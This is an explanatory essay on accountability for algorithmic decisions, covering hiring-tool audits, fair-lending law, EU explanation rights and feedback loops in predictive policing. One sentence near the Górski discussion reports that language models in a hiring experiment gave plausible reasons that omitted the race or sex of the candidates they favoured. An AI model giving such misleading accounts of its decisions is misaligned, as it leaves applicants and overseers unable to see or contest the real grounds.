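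The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office, review audits more thoroughly and handle complaints better, though better complaint handling will do little for candidates who have no reason to complain. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

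The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months and has more money and staff. The city is also developing a wider strategy for regulating how AI affects workers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Stricter enforcement could produce more and better audits, but it would not oblige an employer to change a tool with a ratio of 0.33, because New York's system "left remediation to other mechanisms" (*Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

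### Audits that lend credibility without scrutiny

A weak audit can be worse than none if people believe it. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

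The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to a US regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services in the same period.

Even an independent and critical audit can lead to little change. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned an audit led by Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official. The final report described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. Rashad Robinson, who led one of the groups that had asked for the audit, said it could not bring change unless Facebook acted on it.

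Facebook's auditors could criticise the company but could not require it to do anything. In Bovens's terms, the company gave an account of itself, but nobody could impose consequences. New York's law has a similar gap, since it lets the city fine an employer for failing to publish a ratio but not for the ratio itself.

### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

US credit law has traditionally gone further. Under the third step of the disparate impact test, even if a harmful model predicted defaults, the lender had to consider whether another model would predict them equally well with less harm.

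Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a system with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate and less discriminatory alternative, because many models can fit the same data about equally well. A lender whose system has a disparate impact still has to find that alternative.

The simplest search is called drop-one. The lender removes one input, rebuilds the model, records its accuracy and impact ratio, and then puts the input back and removes the next. Suppose Ruth's lender gets these results, with accuracy measured by the AUC:

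| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.60 |
| Without postcode | 0.797 | 0.72 |
| Without credit history | 0.782 | 0.63 |
| Without income | 0.741 | 0.78 |

If the lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it will keep the original model. If it accepts a 1% loss, which lowers the AUC to 0.792, it can drop the postcode and raise the ratio to 0.72. Drop-one cannot find a model that keeps every input but combines them differently, and it works badly when another input, such as the branch, can substitute for the one removed.

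A broader search builds thousands of models with different inputs and settings, and picks the fairest of those that are accurate enough. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) formalise the search as minimising a gap between groups while keeping the model's errors within firm limits. Someone still has to choose which gap to minimise and where to set the limits. People have largely overlooked this part of the law, which Gillis and Meursault (2024) attribute to a lack of clear guidelines and standard methods.

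If a lender searches through thousands of models, some will look fair on its records by luck, so it should check the model it chooses on applications not used in the search.

### How American lenders search in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders check their models for bias. Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually sort models by risk and look for inputs that are proxies for protected traits. Some lenders put inputs on a green, yellow or red list and ban the red ones. The riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, then usually go through a disparate impact test.

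For loans other than mortgages, lenders generally do not know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. New York forbids auditors of hiring tools from making such estimates. Lenders therefore have fewer gaps in their data than these auditors, but more mistakes about people's race.

Most participants said drop-one was their main way of looking for a fairer model, although several thought it no longer worked for complex models. A few described searching through thousands of candidate models and accepting a 1% or 2% loss in performance. By contrast, a lawyer said their bank often saw little value in statistical testing if a model used only ordinary credit data.

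How much accuracy a lender will give up to reduce discrimination is usually a business decision, and often the answer is none. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another asked why a lender would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before rebuilding it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce discrimination. This seems a fair challenge, because it is hard to argue that avoiding a loss is a business necessity when the same loss is too small to justify rebuilding a model. The lender could reply that it tolerates the slippage only because rebuilding is expensive, whereas it would be choosing the less accurate model deliberately.

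Legal caution is another obstacle. Many lenders fear that using data on race while building a model would itself count as disparate treatment, so they keep these data from their modellers. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after it failed a test but were not allowed to see the results. Another institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it so that they cannot work out the demographic data by trial and error. Black and colleagues do not accept that the law requires so much caution.

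Regulators' examinations motivated lenders more than lawsuits did. Examiners visit lenders routinely, even without a complaint, and can tell them to fix weaknesses. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, their institution "wouldn't even do this review". But examinations can encourage lenders to produce paperwork instead of fairer models. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search to show the regulator.

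The researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts and relied on participants' own accounts, so the study cannot show how common each practice is. But it gives reason to doubt that New York can get similar results from published ratios alone. Lenders tested their models because they expected someone with power over them to ask about the results.

### The 2026 credit rule

The federal government has now removed part of the reason for these searches. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, referred to the effects test for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, once took the test seriously, and one of its officials said that lenders must look for less discriminatory alternatives and keep testing their models after launch,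 according to NCRC's *CFPB puts lenders fintechs on notice*.

Under new leadership, the CFPB published a rule in April 2026 that removed the effects test with effect from 21 July, and the regulation now states that the act does not provide for one. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected trait, or use a neutral-looking input as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a group. Ruth's lender therefore breaks the rule if it penalises certain postcodes in order to exclude an ethnic group, but probably not if it penalises them because a computer found that postcodes predict default.

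The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the statute. It argues that the act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not allow claims based on effects alone, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports. It also concludes that matching the regulation to the statute mattered more than people's reliance on the old version.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and NCLC argues that the Supreme Court accepted claims based on effects under similar wording in employment law. Committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress wanted the same approach for credit. Congress later amended the act several times without removing the effects test from the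 regulation.

Much depends on a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that a discrimination law covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset behind them. It relied partly on a phrase in the housing law about making homes "otherwise" unavailable. The credit act has no equivalent phrase, which is the strongest point in the CFPB's favour. The CFPB's opponents have the stronger historical argument, and courts have consistently read the credit act as covering disparate impact, according to Black and colleagues. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they can decide the question themselves.

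### The lawsuits and what remains of the test

Two lawsuits against the rule are pending. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the act and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it. It also says the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did not respond adequately to the more than 60,000 it received. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

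The disparate impact test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on the test. Several states have laws that may apply it to other loans. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026.

Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association objects that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory option existed. The association argues that the safest response for lenders would be to consider race when lending, which federal law forbids. The objection to census figures has some force, because the people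 who apply to a lender may differ from the local population. The claim that lenders would have to consider race is less convincing, because a lender that drops a postcode deduction narrows the gap without treating any applicant differently because of race. No judge has yet ruled on these arguments.

The change in supervision may matter as much as the change in the rule. Cooley reports that the OCC, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its fair lending examinations. Participants had told Black and colleagues that lenders tested for bias mainly because of such examinations. One lawyer added that testing when the law doesn't require it could increase a firm's legal risk, since a record of a disparity might help someone sue. Some lenders will probably test less, although state laws and the chance that a court will restore the federal disparate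 impact test give them reasons to continue.

Lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused, so Ruth can find out why she did not get a car loan. But the federal credit rule no longer requires her lender to justify its formula or look for a fairer one when approval rates are 60% for one group and 36% for another.

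## Can a person use an explanation to contest a decision?

Suppose Ruth's second lender operates in the European Union. Its formula gives her 44 points, she needs 50, and a computer sends the refusal before anyone looks at her application. Ruth thinks it is unfair to count her postcode against her. To contest the refusal on that ground, she first has to learn that the lender used her postcode. She then has to find someone who will consider her objection and can change the decision.

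### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

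If she asks about such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) requires the lender to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

Credit-scoring companies have resisted such requests by arguing that they only calculate scores and leave the decisions to others, and that the calculation is a trade secret. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has ruled on both arguments.

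### The SCHUFA judgment

The first ruling was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

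OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low, so the score significantly affected people. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the score. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

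The ruling prevents a lender and a scoring company from each sending Ruth to the other. But it probably does not cover a lender whose staff genuinely weigh an outside score alongside other factors. It also did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. German law permits the use of scores under certain conditions. For example, a score must not rest on address data alone, and a company that uses addresses must tell people beforehand. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether this law was a valid authorisation under Article 22, which that court seriously doubted.

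### What a company has to explain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company sent CK a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

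An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The decision became final, but the company told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, found that the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account.

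The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result in their own case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system however complex it is. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision under Article 22 until they understand why the company made it.

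The word "actually" matters to someone in CK's position. If the company's real assessment differed from the flattering one it sent her, it has to explain the difference.

The judges also suggested that a national court could accept a kind of counterfactual explanation. But if the lender told Ruth only that she would have got the loan with 10,000 more in income, it would leave out her postcode, so its letter probably wouldn't meet the judgment's other requirements. It would be better for the lender to list all three inputs and explain how each affected her score. It could also send its formula, which is only one line long, because the judges had much more complex formulas in mind.

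### Who decides on trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

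This means the company does not decide what to withhold, whereas a lender in Colorado can withhold a trade secret as long as it says so. But CK may still not see the formula or the list of other people's scores. A judge may examine them and disclose only part, and CK would then have to trust the judge's check of the rest.

In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association to alert it to the judgment. Such reminders may help more people than lawsuits do, because few people would pursue a case for years over €10 a month. After winning her first case, CK waited more than five years for this ruling, which did not give her a phone contract.

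### The consumer credit directive and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have also had rights under a new consumer credit directive, which applies through national laws. Under Article 18(8), if a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, express a view, and request a review. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that this right is easier to invoke than the one in the GDPR, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Ruth could use it even if a loan officer had signed the refusal.

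The directive may also help Ruth with the substance of her complaint. It requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Ruth could argue that her postcode is not a financial circumstance. The lender would presumably reply that it predicts defaults, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that makes it relevant.

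Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a job applicant rejected by a recruiter after a program scored their CV, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a review of the decision.

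Górski argues that Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right. This seems correct for an ordinary consumer loan, but under that wording Article 86 may still cover loans outside the Consumer Credit Directive, such as mortgages. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because the article depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the EU changed the timetable for high-risk systems during 2026.

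### American adverse action notices

In the United States, a lender that refused Ruth credit would have to give her the specific main reasons, or tell her that she could ask for them, whether or not a computer had made the decision. It could not just say that her score was too low. If the lender had relied on a credit report, she could also get a copy and dispute mistakes in it.

The CFPB had issued guidance warning lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but lenders still have to give those reasons because the credit act and its regulation require them.

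Applicants get the American notice without having to sue over the meaning of "logic", and they get it even when a person made the decision. However, the American laws do not give Ruth a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal, as the European ones do. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that applicants cannot use such a notice to test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the decision, or to compare their result with those of similar applicants. The main reasons also depend on whom the lender compares Ruth with, so they can leave out the one she would object to.

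### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine when a counterfactual explanation gives someone grounds to contest a decision. They require it to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but not to prove that the decision was wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. If an employer's model would have offered someone an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that fact alone may justify a review. Often the person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs and did badly on the employers' personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he also had to show that his condition had affected the result and did not affect his work.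 He had reports from earlier jobs as evidence.

People tend to object to the use of things they can't easily change, such as their race or age, so a lender that sends only advice they can act on will often leave out the counterfactual they need to contest the decision. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which changing an improper factor reverses the decision, even if a smaller change to another factor would also have reversed it. Ruth could then object to the use of her postcode even if an extra 10,000 in income is the smaller change by the lender's measure.

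But someone has to find that counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. With one alternative for each trait, there are three combinations to check for two traits, 31 for five, and 63 for six.

Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is likely to develop chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. This makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He could use the explanation to show that the pattern does not apply to him, but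 only if he knew a lot about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be much simpler. The CJEU made a similar distinction in CK's case, treating the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation.

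### Explanation or justification?

Górski's more basic objection to what lenders send people is that most explanation methods are meant to help developers find faults in their models. Lawyers shown the output of these methods in earlier experiments did not know how to use it, and borrowers are unlikely to do better. Górski therefore thinks a lender that sends people weights and formulas may formally comply with the law without helping them.

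Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead, as courts do. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but not the brain activity that led to the verdict. A judge who relied on an expert cannot just report the expert's decision, and a bank that relies on a scoring company should not be able to do so either. To justify its decision to Ruth, the lender would have to say why it thinks it is entitled to count a postcode against someone, as it would in Vredenburgh's normative explanation.

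This convincingly explains what a bare list of numbers leaves out. It also fits the CJEU's view that a complex formula is not an explanation. But Górski goes too far in saying the numerical weights are of no use to the borrower. Ruth was 6 points short and lost 10 for her postcode, so these two numbers show that the postcode deduction put her below the threshold.

A justification can also leave out factors that produced the decision. The comparison with judges hides this weakness because an appeal court can overturn a verdict if the stated reasons do not support it, whatever the judge privately thought. A lender could write a good justification for refusing Ruth that mentions only her modest income and short credit history, even though someone with the same income and history at an unlisted address would have got the loan. To be useful to her, the justification has to cover the factors that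 produced the refusal, so the lender needs an accurate technical account before it can write one.

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit false statements. That would need careful checking, because in the hiring experiment described earlier, language models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the race or sex of the candidates they favoured.

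### Stewart's 168 cases

Stewart argues that neither kind of account is enough without evidence, and divides the ways in which a challenge can fail into five:

1. Ruth does not learn why the lender refused her.
2. She gets an explanation but has no evidence with which to check or challenge it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. She can appeal, but the reviewer has no clear standard for deciding.
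5. She wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Stewart thinks that laws on explanations mostly address the first problem. This slightly understates what the GDPR does, since it also gives people someone to complain to. But Article 22 does not specify when a reviewer must change a decision, so an employee of the lender could read Ruth's objection, look at her score and refuse her again.

To test the importance of evidence, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, an order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

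| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access succeeded (93%), compared with 1 of the 11 without any (9%). All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms, and Stewart attributes these failures to the platforms' immunity under American law. The one success without access concerned mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in California, which the state reversed after a public outcry.

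The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People with access to evidence succeeded in 94% of cases, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. In four cases, people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

These figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies may settle when the evidence is damaging. Government agencies and well-funded groups also choose their cases and are good at getting evidence.

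The coding adds to the problem. Stewart coded all the cases alone, although a second coding of 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access for 47. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and claimants who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway. The number of failures without access also varies within the study. Another table implies 1 success in 13 cases without access, while the full list has 1 in 14. The list records three of the failed claims as having no access, but Stewart discusses them in the text as cases where access was not enough.

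The study also counts OQ's case against Hesse and CK's case as successes. Both women won important rulings about their rights, but neither ruling gave them what the companies had refused. The study therefore supports the claim that people rarely win in court without evidence more strongly than the claim that having evidence would get Ruth her loan.

### Loomis and the Houston teachers

One failed challenge was *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a report in which COMPAS rated him a high risk for re-arrest. The developer of COMPAS kept the calculation secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

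The court disagreed. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But the court said judges must not let such scores determine a sentence, and it required reports containing them to warn of the tool's limitations. Checking the inputs would have let Loomis correct a conviction listed by mistake, but it would not have helped him if COMPAS had given too much weight to one listed correctly.

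Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers could not reproduce their scores. They sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

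The cases differ partly in how much depended on the score. The judge who sentenced Loomis had other grounds for the sentence, while a low score could be the main reason for dismissing a teacher. The Houston judge also dealt with secrecy differently from the CJEU. The company could keep its formula secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores. Under this approach, a court doesn't have to decide how much of a formula to reveal, and public bodies have a reason to buy software that people can check.

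Stewart's list does not include the Houston case, which might have counted as a second success without access to evidence. Neither case would help Ruth directly, because due process applies to public bodies and her lender is a private company.

### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes letting people run altered versions of their own application through the system. After a refusal, Ruth would have 30 days to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered applications to the version of the model used to refuse her, and would see the scores but not the model itself. Changing only her postcode to an unlisted one would raise her score from 44 to 54. Because this would reverse the decision, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the lender would have to justify the difference. If the lender had deleted that version of the model, the presumption would be in her favour.

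A similar approach has already worked informally. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software filtered out older applicants. According to the commission's complaint, a woman the company had rejected applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview.

Companies will object that people could use the tests to copy the model or to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 attempts reveal less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. That may be true of a complicated model, but Ruth's lender has a very simple one. She already knows her own score, so she could work out the weights for income, credit history and postcode with three tests, changing one input each time. She still wouldn't know which other postcodes were on the list. But an applicant who learns that income counts for 0.6 points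 per thousand can't easily use that to fake a payslip.

A lender could also cheat by treating test applications more fairly than real ones. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, compulsory records of how the system handles tests, and penalties like those for cheating in emissions tests.

The harder problem is knowing what to test. Huang and Grote also want people to be able to question a model several times, but they point out that Behm might not have realised that his bipolar disorder had anything to do with a personality test. Fifty tests could cover every combination of five traits, but not of six. Stewart proposes a standard set of tests that runs automatically and produces a plain-language report. Huang and Grote would add caseworkers who know the law, the statistics and the model, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask about a headache. They accept that this would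 be expensive and leave open how much cost is tolerable. A caseworker who had seen other refusals by Ruth's lender might tell her to change the postcode first.

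## How can a whole system be biased when each model passes its checks?

Suppose Ruth changes the postcode, wins her appeal and persuades the lender to delete the postcode from the formula. An auditor then finds that the formula predicts defaults equally well in every district. People from Ruth's district could still do worse than they should, for reasons a test of the formula would miss. The formula may predict the wrong thing, or the lender may have built it from records distorted by its own refusals. Every other lender may use the same formula. The lender may also apply it under rules that are harder on some people than others.

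### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

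The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

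The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the model. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate explanation of the score would not have revealed the understated need either, because it would have correctly attributed low scores to low medical bills.

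The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
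| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these targets could seem like a sensible measure of who needs help, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first to the last.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, which was not statistically different from the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

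The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new version on existing records, and it had not yet reached hospitals, so the study shows that the repair was possible but not that Black patients received more care.

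Later work has tried to catch such errors sooner. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* checks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and passed the model. Other faults are easier to find. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a kidney function formula that implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. The formula adjusted openly for race, so anyone who read it could have questioned the adjustment.

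Changing a model's target works when the target stands in for something people can measure better. Ruth's lender has less room to do this because its model already predicts what it wants to know, which is who will repay. If employers discriminate against her neighbours by paying them less, the neighbours will find it harder to repay, and an accurate model will carry that disadvantage into lending decisions.

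### Patrols that justify more patrols

Some police forces have used software to decide where to patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used it to look for drug crime. They applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

Police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The algorithm followed the police records, so it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and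 added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the places it was already targeting.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
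2. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to that district and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B. But B gains balls in the urn slightly faster, which makes visits to B more likely, and those visits add balls even faster. In the long run, every patrol goes to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the final division depends on luck and the urn's starting balls.

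Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose filtering the crimes that officers find before the model learns from them. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should discard 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With 1,000 patrols and a crime rate of 10% in both districts, officers would find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the filter would leave 9 in each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept the predictions close to the correct ratio. The filter relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they search people more readily in one district.

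Fraud checks can create the same loop. Suppose a benefits office makes 800 checks in one district and 200 in another, and 2% of claims in each are fraudulent. It will find 16 cases in the first district and 4 in the second. If it allocates next year's checks in proportion to the cases it found, the first district will get 80% of them again. Dividing the cases by the number of checks would show that the fraud rates are equal.

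The results of a field experiment in policing are less alarming. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two methods. About twice as many arrests were made in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

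The algorithm in this trial learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues are less optimistic about algorithms that learn from arrests or from crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. They accept that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. A feedback loop that builds up over months would also be hard to detect by comparing days within the same division, because both kinds of day add to the same crime records. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote the paper that published PredPol's algorithm.

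Lum replies to some of these objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. She notes that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods, and that a feedback loop can distort records that were representative at the start. Even so, the loop is likely to be much stronger for drug crime, where police produce many of the records, than for burglary. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the Oakland study did not use predictions that police had acted on, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

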